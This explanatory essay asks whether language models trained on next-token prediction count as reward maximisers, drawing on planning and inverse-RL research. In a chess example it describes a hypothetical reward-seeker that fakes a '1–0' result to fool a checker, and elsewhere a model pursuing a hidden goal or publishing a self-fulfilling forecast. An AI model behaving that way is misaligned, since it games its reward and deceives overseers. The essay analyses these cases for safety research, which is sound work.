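# Whether language models trained on next-token prediction are reward maximisers, and what their training data implies

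## Next-token prediction, reward, and four senses of "reward maximiser"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece, or token. Developers make one by adjusting a large neural network until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast corpus of web pages, books and articles. Researchers call this task next-token prediction and this stage of training pretraining. A base model is a model that has had no other training.

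In reinforcement learning, a different branch of machine learning, a system takes actions that lead to a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. People who write about AI often apply these terms to language models. They argue that the model maximises a reward, that the reward is accurate prediction, and that the model is therefore a kind of optimiser with predicting text as its goal. Whether any of that is right depends on what "reward maximiser" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings. The weakest is true of anything that behaves at all, and the strongest implies quite specific misbehaviour.

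### How a base model learns

A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates next-token training with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given "The quick brown fox", the model outputs a probability for each one, and training raises the probability of "jumps". Given "The quick brown fox jumps", training raises the probability of "over". Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

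Training lowers the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0 when $p$ is 1. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If 60% of authors continue a certain passage with one word and 40% with another, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that puts all its probability on the more common word has infinite loss whenever the other word comes next.

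During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the text used for the next. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When generating text, a sampling program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

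### Generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard way to describe text generation in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. The process begins with a prompt and ends at a special end-of-text token.

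A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model therefore is a policy as it stands. A reward is a number attached to an action in a state, and the return is the sum of rewards over a whole sequence. (Writers on reinforcement learning also use "return" for the sum from one action onwards, often with later rewards counting for less.)

The text provides the state, the action and the transition, but an ordinary corpus contains no rewards. Anyone who describes a base model as a reward maximiser therefore has to get the reward from somewhere else. The four claims below differ in their source of reward and in their conclusions.

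### Four claims

The mildest claim is that the training objective can be written as a reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, do this by treating each single token as a complete episode, an episode being the stretch of actions that one reward covers. Let $x$ be the token in the corpus, $s$ the text before it, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the model's probability for token $a$. The reward is $1/\pi(a \mid s)$ if $a$ matches $x$ and zero otherwise. A basic reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient, pushes up the probability of each action in proportion to its reward. Applied here it gives

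$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi(x \mid s).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a=x)$ removes every term but one, the probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is exactly the update of ordinary next-token training.

This reward is odd, though, because it depends on the model's current probabilities. The reward for a correct token is 100 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, but only 2 if the model gave it 0.5. The average reward is always 1, because $p \times 1/p = 1$, so it doesn't rise during training. The two procedures agree only on the direction of each step. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), which uses the same reading for training on example answers, adds that the contexts still come from the recorded data. Training never uses complete sequences generated by the model. The claim is therefore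 true of the training procedure, but it leaves open what the finished model is like.

An as-if maximiser is a system whose behaviour is optimal for at least one reward function, regardless of its internal workings. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that any policy with a definite action for every history meets this definition. The proof uses a utility function (a score for outcomes, here playing the part of reward) that gives 1 whenever the action is the one the policy would take after that history, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal because it gets the maximum score at every step. Even a broken thermostat is therefore an as-if maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.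 Shah's construction requires a policy without randomness, but Rafailov and colleagues prove a counterpart for language models, in which the model's internal scores for tokens serve as estimates of future reward.

Calling a system goal-directed is a stronger claim, because the goal must help predict the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper defines behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that it is "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that the system is optimising a given utility function. In its example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or its right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese beats random guessing by 0.69, the maximum with two options. If it goes to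 the cheese 80% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.19. The paper also proves that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

The goal must be simple and must carry over to new situations, otherwise this definition is no different from the as-if one. Shah's utility function predicts a policy perfectly only because it copies the policy, so nobody could write it down without already knowing what the system will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the behavioural definition is still too permissive unless qualified. MacDermott and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

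Last, a reward-seeker is a system that chooses actions because they lead to reward. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, describes the classic case in *Fitness-Seekers* as a model that chooses whatever leads to higher reward on the current training episode. Such a system pursues reward even when that conflicts with the intended task. If a bug let it overwrite the reward that training uses, it would do so, even if the task were left undone. Redwood Research separates this from a rote habit such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, which may earn reward without aiming at it. A reward-seeker is one kind of goal-directed system, and many others would have goals other than reward.

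### The four claims on a chess commentary

Suppose a base model is continuing a written commentary on a beginner's chess game. After three moves, Black has offered a pawn as part of a known trap. If White's knight takes it, Black's queen comes out with a strong attack. The text breaks off at "White, in his first tournament, now plays", and the next token is the move (in practice a move may take several tokens). Suppose also that 60% of such passages in the corpus continue with the capture and 40% with a safer move, and that the model is trained well enough to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

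Wu and colleagues show that the training that produced this model can be written as a reward, but this does not imply that the model maximises a natural choice of reward, such as one point whenever its output matches the move in the record. A maximiser of that reward would always output the capture and match 60% of the records, while the model, sampled at its own probabilities, matches only 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Nor does the model maximise White's chances of winning, since a player trying to win would leave the pawn alone. The as-if claim can fail in this way only if someone specifies the reward beforehand, because otherwise there is always some reward that fits the model's behaviour.

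If the model keeps generating, it continues with Black's queen move, the attack and White's resignation. Prompted with another passage, it produces a short draw between two tired grandmasters, then a list of prize money. Some reward function rates all of this as optimal, so the model is an as-if maximiser. But neither "White wins" nor "Black wins" is a good guide to what it will output. "Whatever this commentator would plausibly write next" is a much better guide, and it refers to no result that the model brings about on the board. Accurate prediction might be the model's goal, but that needs a separate argument, because the existence of a fitting reward function doesn't establish it.

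To illustrate the last gap, between goal-directed models and reward-seekers, suppose a developer trains the model further by letting it choose White's moves. A checking program gives a reward of 1 when the transcript ends in "1–0", the notation for a White win. After this training, the model finds strong moves for White even in positions unlike any in its training. The goal "White wins" now predicts its behaviour well in new situations, so the model is goal-directed. But the program checks only the last line, so a reward-seeker that has learned this could output "Black resigns, 1–0" after the third move and get the full reward. A model that has also learned this but keeps playing good chess is goal-directed without being a reward-seeker. If the program checked every move properly, the two models might produce identical games, in which case an observer could not tell them apart by watching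 them play.

### Why the data matters

A base model learns by copying. Researchers who train robots or game-playing programs would call this behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by predicting what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. A model trained this way can acquire only the goals and competence that the recorded behaviour reveals.

Chess commentary reveals only some of a player's reasoning and goals. It gives the moves, a few remarks and the result, but it rarely describes the four other moves a grandmaster spent twenty minutes rejecting. If a player needed only a draw to win the tournament and the commentator did not mention it, her cautious play will look weak because the text omits her goal. The next-token prediction loss also does not favour good moves over bad ones, so a model that accurately predicts a corpus of beginners' games will produce beginners' moves.

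So we cannot determine from the loss formula alone whether a base model has anything like a goal, or how good it would be at pursuing one. Both depend heavily on how much of the corpus consists of complete action sequences, which record what an agent observed, considered, did and obtained, from start to outcome. For example, a move recorded without the reasons for it is only part of such a sequence.

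### Base models and products

The assistants and agents that people use are base models that have been trained further. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual stages of this post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on thousands to millions of labelled examples. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to imitate the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

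Fine-tuning on example answers changes the data but keeps the objective. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* treats it as the same thing as pretraining, since the model learns to predict the next token in both. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change, because the model now produces whole responses of its own and software computes a numerical reward. In the classical set-up that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the score for the response arrives only at the final token, and a penalty along the way discourages the model from drifting far from its earlier version. Wu and colleagues note that for mathematics and programming, developers can use rewards that a program verifies, such as whether the code passes its tests.

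The answer may therefore differ between the base model and the post-trained model. A base model that does not seek reward could learn to do so in post-training, or it could end up with only a set of habits that reward strengthened. Researchers disagree about which to expect.

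## Whether prediction accuracy is a reward the model pursues

Accurate prediction is the obvious candidate for a reward that a base model maximises. It is usually measured by the log score, $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so its maximum is 0. Training raises the log score, but this doesn't settle whether the trained model pursues it, meaning that it chooses outputs because they lead to a better score. Much of the evidence on that question comes from researchers looking inside models for signs of planning.

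### The reward hidden in the loss

By the identity in the previous section, the next-token update is also a policy-gradient update, which changes the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The reward is $1/p$ for a recorded token to which the model gave probability $p$. Wu and colleagues get this result only by treating $1/p$ as a fixed number during each step. Suppose the recorded token has a probability of 0.01, so its reward is 100. If the reward is held at 100, raising the probability to 0.012 raises the expected reward from 1 to 1.2. At the next step, though, the reward is recalculated as $1/0.012$, or about 83, and the expected reward is back to 1. A system that pursued this reward could never increase it in expectation. Training instead raises the log score on the corpus.

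In next-token training, each episode is one token long, and the model's output has no effect on the text that determines its score. Suppose half the documents in a corpus are the same prayer and half are lists of lottery numbers, and the first token reveals which kind of document it is. After that token, the prayer is perfectly predictable, while the model's loss on each list is 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) The best a model can do is give each opening a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 nats on the first token and 10 on the rest. Raising the probability of the prayer to 0.9 increases the average first-token loss to 1.20, and the loss on the rest stays at 10 because half the documents are still lottery numbers. Choosing a prayer instead of a list would reduce the loss by 20 nats, but the model can't choose its documents during next-token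 training.

### Covering the text and matching it

The factor $1/p$ in the reward makes a large difference to what training produces. Suppose a question in the corpus has the answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. The table compares two ways of scoring a model, by its average loss on the recorded answers and by the share of its sampled answers that match the record.

| Model's probability of "yes" | Average loss (nats) | Share of samples that match |
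|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.60 |

As in the chess example, a model minimises its loss by copying the proportions in the text. If it were instead given a reward of 1 for matching the text and 0 otherwise, it would maximise its reward by always giving the more common answer.

Let $q$ be the probability of "yes", and let the network control it through a single internal score for "yes" relative to "no". Next-token training changes that score in proportion to $0.6 - q$, which is positive below 0.6 and negative above it, so $q$ settles at 0.6. The match reward changes the score in proportion to $0.2\,q(1-q)$, which is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so $q$ keeps moving towards 1.

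Suppose the model's probability for "no" has drifted to 0.001. In the fixed text, 40% of the answers are still "no", and each one gives a loss of 6.9 nats, so the correction is strong. If the model learns only from its own samples, it outputs "no" about once in a thousand tries, so it has almost no examples of "no" to learn from. The factor $1/p$ compensates exactly for this rarity by giving a reward of 1,000 when the model samples "no" and the recorded answer is also "no". Without this factor, tokens that already have high probability get most of the reinforcement. This is why learning from fixed text tends to cover everything that people wrote, whereas reward on a model's own samples tends to concentrate on whatever scores best.

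Developers can also adjust the reward between steps of this kind. Wu and colleagues replaced $1/p$ with $(1/p)^{(1-p)^\beta}$, where $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training and a negative $\beta$ gives larger rewards for correct tokens. They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens and found that a negative $\beta$ made the models' probabilities more concentrated without much change in final predictive performance. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the more concentrated models did better than the more diverse ones. They had expected most people to assume the reverse, since a diverse model explores more. Log score is therefore one of several possible training signals, and it is the one that rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data.

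### Reinforcement Pre-Training

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the plain match reward, but had it reason before predicting. Given a passage, the model writes a chain of thought (reasoning in ordinary text) and then a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

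"Reinforcement Pre-Training" took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that already had basic reasoning skills, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Because many tokens are easy to predict without any thought, the paper used a smaller model to filter those out.

On held-out text from the same collection, accuracy at the hardest positions rose from 20.4% for the starting model to 23.8% for the trained model. With easier positions included, it rose from 41.6% to 45.1%. The starting model predicted directly in these comparisons. When it reasoned first, its accuracy was below 4%, probably because it had never learned to use reasoning for this unusual task. The trained model also improved on general tests, including from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Further ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics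 text instead reduced the starting model's accuracy on a set of problems with checkable answers from 51.2% to 10.7%. The text contains worked solutions without the long deliberation that the starting model relied on, so learning to copy it may have damaged that habit.

An accuracy gain of three or four points is real but modest, and accuracy is what this reward favours. As the table above shows, accuracy can rise while the model's probabilities get worse.

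Dong and colleagues trained a model to take intermediate steps towards accurate prediction, which ordinary pretraining never directly does. The reasoning tokens received no reward by themselves and were useful only because they led to a correct prediction. However, the only steps the model could take were steps of reasoning, and nothing it wrote could change the real continuation.

### What selects a model and what it aims at

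Training keeps the changes to a network that lower its loss. This explains why the finished model predicts well, but the model need not represent the loss or choose outputs by their effect on it. A breeder who keeps the winners of sheepdog trials gets dogs that are good at herding, and the dogs know nothing about the prizes. (The slogan "reward is not the optimization target" makes the same point about reinforcement learning.)

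A model that uses what it has learned about grammar, facts and authors could give the same probabilities on every training text as a model whose goal is to score well. The training score would then not distinguish them, as with the two chess models in the previous section. They would behave differently only if some other action, such as making the text easier to predict, would improve the score.

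Some writers on AI safety argue that pretraining gives little reason to expect the second kind of model. Their argument depends on instrumentality, their term for the degree to which a system takes steps only as a means to something else. A program that learns a game with thousands of moves before any reward has to learn a policy made almost entirely of such steps. A next-token predictor gets its score immediately, on text it cannot alter. No sequence of actions in the world would improve that score, so training has no reason to reinforce anything like gathering resources, persuading people or making the future more predictable.

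This argument is strong for outward behaviour but weaker for what happens inside the network. A single prediction involves many internal steps, each useful only for what it contributes to the result.

The opposing argument is that a network has limited computation for each token, which forces trade-offs between what it works out and what it stores for later. Fixed habits can settle many of these trade-offs, but a network with a part that weighed the likely consequences of each option might settle them better across a wide range of texts, in which case training would favour it. Nobody can be sure that this part would confine itself to predicting text in unfamiliar situations. In the most worrying version, the model acquires some other goal and predicts well only because doing so protects that goal.

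Defenders of the first argument reply that training would probably find simpler mechanisms first, and that a single prediction leaves little room for elaborate scheming. Argument alone can't settle the matter, but researchers can test part of it by checking whether models perform computation at one token to help predict later ones, and how they do it.

### Preparing for later tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a set of internal numbers, called a hidden state, at every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones, so during training the loss at token 20 can adjust the computation at token 5. The episode is one token long in terms of outputs, but the training signal for internal computation extends across the whole passage.

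Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the current one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help later ones too.

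To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at each position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but training does not shape those states to help later predictions. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching matters.

The first experiment used an artificial task that needs preparation. At each position the model sees a random number $x$. It usually only has to output that number, but occasionally it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. Ordinary models learned to compute the sines in advance even when the sum came up only 1% of the time. Their scaled error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. So next-token training can teach a model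 to compute values it may never need.

The effect was much smaller in real text. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context without preparing for later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine also estimated how much preparing for later predictions reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the present one. They trained another model to make only the present prediction from the ordinary model's earlier hidden states, and its loss was 3.26, an improvement of 0.02. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

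*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories (3.29 for myopic training against 2.53 for ordinary training). The myopic models still learned grammar about as well, so the preparation seems to help with something more complex than grammar. The two studies used different models and corpora, so the gaps are hard to compare. Both also trained on stretches of 64 tokens, which are too short to reveal preparation for anything further ahead.

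Rofin and colleagues add a third reason why a model might compute something with no immediate use. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also tends to happen at others. They tested this with a model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. The model also tracks squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than squares that do. Both pre-caching and shared parameters contributed to this tracking. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, they examined which internal features help to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mainly affect later outputs were less useful for this than features that mainly affect the next output, which favours breadcrumbs over planning at that range.

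### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse gives a clearer test, because the rhyme comes many tokens after the model could first choose it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The earlier researchers found internal signs of "rabbit" at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When they suppressed these signs, Haiku often ended the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the words before the rhyme. The earlier study covered a few examples in one proprietary model, which had also gone through post-training.

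Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. To test for both, they computed the average difference between a model's hidden states after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, and added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line, a technique called steering. In one couplet, steering changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

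Steering worked about as well as normal rhyming, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. To check that the intermediate words had changed in a useful way, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it was supposed to rhyme with. In a similar test on questions, steering changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The effects were stronger in larger models and in post-trained ones.

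*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports more mixed results for Qwen-3 models. Steering the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But when the researchers gave a model those changed words without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They conclude that these models plan forward but show no strong backward planning. The disagreement may come partly from the tests, since the first line is still in the model's context and favors the original rhyme.

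*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes, which are simple programs trained to read information out of hidden states. As Qwen, Gemma and Llama models got larger, probes became better at reading the coming rhyme at the line break, relative to the first word of the new line. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information but not that the model uses it, so the steering experiments are better evidence of planning.

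How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from a formal grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead.

These experiments show that next-token predictors sometimes look beyond the next token, but they provide little evidence that a model pursues accuracy. In a couplet, the model plans towards a rhyme, and representing the word a poet is working towards helps it predict the poem. The mechanism also looks specialised. In one version of Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues traced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets to two small components that read from the end of the first line. These components contributed little to question answering, which relied on others. A general planner that weighed consequences across all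 kinds of text would more likely use the same components for both tasks. But the open models they studied are small by current standards, and planning increases with size, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a fixed corpus, people can react to a prediction. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and a run follows 10% of the time. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and a run follows 99% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would each be accurate if published, but the average loss would be 0.325 nats for the first and 0.056 for the second, because a near-certain run is easier to predict.

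A model that pursued a high log score would publish 99% and cause the run. A model that had only learned from records would output 10% if they came from a period of low forecasts, or 99% if they came from a panic. Retraining on the calm or panic that followed would keep its forecast the same. Each round of training treats its records as fixed, so the gradient never compares the two outcomes. Ordinary next-token training can therefore sustain a self-fulfilling prediction without giving the model any reason to seek or avoid one.

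The planning experiments above do not test for this, because they all concern words within a single passage. The incentive would change if developers scored outputs after those outputs had affected the world. Suppose they rewarded a translation model for its average accuracy over a whole live conversation. If a slightly odd choice of words turned the conversation towards the weather, which is easy to translate, the reward would rise, and training could reinforce that choice even if the model had no representation of why it worked.

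## The proof that every language model is optimal for some reward

Even if a base model does not pursue accurate prediction, its behaviour is always optimal for some reward. Shah's proof of this covers only policies without randomness, whereas a language model gives many tokens a real chance at each step. A system that maximised reward alone would do that only if all those tokens led to exactly the same return. The proof for language models therefore uses an objective that values randomness in itself, in addition to reward.

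### A bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, it is $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is 0 when one option is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.39 for four equally likely options. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its total reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of each choice. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

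Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on, counting the reward for $a$ and all later rewards and bonuses. In each state the agent has to find the probabilities that maximise the average of $Q$ plus $\alpha H$. The answer is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}},$$

a formula called the softmax. An action whose Q-value is higher by $\alpha$ is about 2.7 times as likely. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the best action takes all the probability.

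To see why this is the best choice, define the value of a state as $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}$. For any action probabilities, the average of $Q$ plus $\alpha H$ equals $V(s)$ minus $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between those probabilities and the softmax. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the agent can get at most $V(s)$, and only by following the softmax. A policy that does this in every state is soft-optimal.

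### Reading logits as Q-values

A language model uses the same formula in its last step. The network produces a number, called a logit, for every token, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues observe that we can therefore read the logits as Q-values. The model is then soft-optimal for whatever reward has those Q-values, and the remaining step is to find that reward.

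The Bellman equation relates Q-values to rewards. If $s'$ is the text after the model has appended token $a$, then $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, or just $r(s,a)$ if $a$ ends the text. Rearranging gives $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. The softmax formula also gives $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$, so

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

The implied reward for a token is $\alpha$ times its log-probability, plus the value of the text before the token is added, minus the value of the text after it is added.

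Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and Q-functions match one to one. Every Q-function has a reward, which the formula above computes. No two rewards share a Q-function, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose two different rewards did share one. If we work backwards from the ends of all possible texts, we reach a first token where the rewards differ. The rewards for everything after that token are the same, so $V(s')$ is the same, and the Q-values must differ by exactly the difference in reward, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works because text only gets longer, so a model can never return to an earlier state. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model "is always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function", though they warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

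### An example with five texts

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has four equally likely endings, and B has only one. If $\alpha = 1$ and the logits are the log-probabilities, every $V$ is 0, because the probabilities at each step add up to 1 and $\log 1 = 0$. The reward for each token is then its log-probability.

| Text | Probability | Reward for first token | Reward for ending | Return |
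|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and one of its four endings | 0.15 each | −0.51 | −1.39 | −1.90 |
| B and its only ending | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |

A policy that maximised return would always write B, but the entropy bonus leads the model to write A 60% of the time. Choosing evenly among the four endings after A adds a bonus of 1.39, which exactly cancels the ending's reward of −1.39. The first tokens then differ only in their own rewards, −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, and the softmax of those rewards is 0.6 and 0.4.

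Over the whole text, the model's average return is −1.50 and its bonus is 1.50, for a total of 0. A policy that always writes B gets −0.92 with no bonus. With these rewards, a policy's total is minus its KL divergence from the model, so policies score higher the more closely they resemble the model, and the model itself gets the maximum of 0.

So a language model maximises its implied reward only in the sense that includes the bonus. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows how much this matters in real text. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without training a separate reward model. They then pushed the maximisation further by generating summaries with beam search, which keeps several of the likeliest partial texts at each step to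 find a text with high total probability. With five beams, the summaries won 10–15% more often against the preferred human summaries, according to GPT-4. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long. One 20-beam summary of a post about a workplace injury went on to copy out the post.

### Next-token prediction as inverse reinforcement learning

The derivation so far takes a finished model and doesn't mention how it was trained. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, connect the implied reward to the training objective. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher observes behaviour and looks for the reward that it optimises. One such method, inverse soft Q-learning, takes a fixed set of recorded behaviour and looks for the Q-function that maximises

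$$\sum \Big[ Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha} \Big],$$

where the outer sum runs over the recorded states and actions. The part after the minus sign is $V(s)$, and $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The whole expression is therefore $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the recorded tokens, which is what next-token training maximises. A model trained on next-token prediction has already solved this inverse problem, and its logits are a solution. Li and colleagues call the resulting reward the endogenous reward.

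A year earlier, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had reached much the same connection by starting from inverse reinforcement learning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary next-token training plus a penalty. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the square of $\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Apart from $\gamma$ and the scale, this is the implied reward squared. The penalty keeps implied rewards small and ties the value at each position to the value at the next.

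Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives plain next-token training, which corresponds to the objective that Li and colleagues use. In this case, nothing connects the values at successive positions except what the model happens to learn. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried positive values of $\lambda$ when fine-tuning T5 and PaLM2 models on tasks such as article summarisation and school mathematics. The models did as well as or somewhat better than they did with ordinary fine-tuning, and their outputs were more varied. The penalty's effect suggests that ordinary training does not capture everything that inverse reinforcement learning can extract from the sequence.

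### Every model passes, including a useless one

The proof does not depend on what the training data contains. Suppose we train a model on random strings from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It learns to give each token the same probability, so its implied reward is −10.4 per token whatever it writes, and it is soft-optimal for that reward. An untrained network with random logits is soft-optimal for a random reward. The proof also does not depend on how capable the model is, although *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes the theory as demonstrating that "sufficiently capable models implicitly encode reward functions".

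The proof has the same weakness as Shah's construction, because it derives the reward from the model's own log-probabilities, much as he derives a utility function from the policy's own choices. No output could count as evidence against its conclusion, so it shows only that language models behave as if they maximise some reward. Showing that they are goal-directed requires separate tests.

Li and colleagues go beyond the algebra by bounding the error in preferences computed from the implied reward. Suppose an expert with an unknown true reward wrote the text, and the model's log-probabilities differ from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ for any token in any context. Take two responses to the same prompt, each $H$ tokens long, and use a standard formula to turn the difference in their rewards into a probability of preferring one to the other. Then the preference computed from the implied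 reward differs from the true preference by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. For 1,000 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.002. A bound of 1 is uninformative, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1. And $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all contexts, including very rare ones, where models are likely to be far off.

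The more important assumption is that the expert was soft-optimal for the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the proof's assumptions. The assumption holds automatically if "true reward" can mean any reward, because any writer's behaviour is soft-optimal for some reward. But then the theorem only guarantees that a good imitation ranks texts much as the original writer's own probabilities would. If "true reward" means something a developer cares about, such as accuracy or good chess, the assumption is that the people who wrote the corpus were good at it, which nobody can prove mathematically.

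In 60% of the games in the chess commentary from the first section, the beginner captures the pawn and falls into the trap. With log-probabilities as logits, the implied reward is −0.51 for the capture and −0.92 for the safer move. An observer who assumed that these players were experts would have to conclude that they wanted to fall into the trap. The implied reward can't distinguish a mistake from a preference, because both appear in the data as something people often do.

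### Different rewards for the same model

A model's probabilities also don't determine a single reward. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the softmax unchanged. In the example with A and B, suppose we add 5 to the logits of the four endings after A. Each ending still has a probability of 0.25, but $V$ after A rises from 0 to 5. The reward for writing A therefore falls from −0.51 to −5.51, and the reward for each ending rises from −1.39 to 3.61. Each text starting with A still has a return of −1.90.

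Researchers call this kind of change reward shaping. It moves reward between the steps of a sequence without affecting which policy is optimal, as a theorem from 1999 establishes. The values cancel because each one is subtracted at one step and added back at the next. Li and colleagues show that the implied reward of a whole response is

$$\alpha \log \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt}).$$

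The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so the ranking of complete responses is fixed even though the rewards of individual tokens are not. The ranking is enough to choose between two answers, but not to identify which word in an answer the model was rewarded for.

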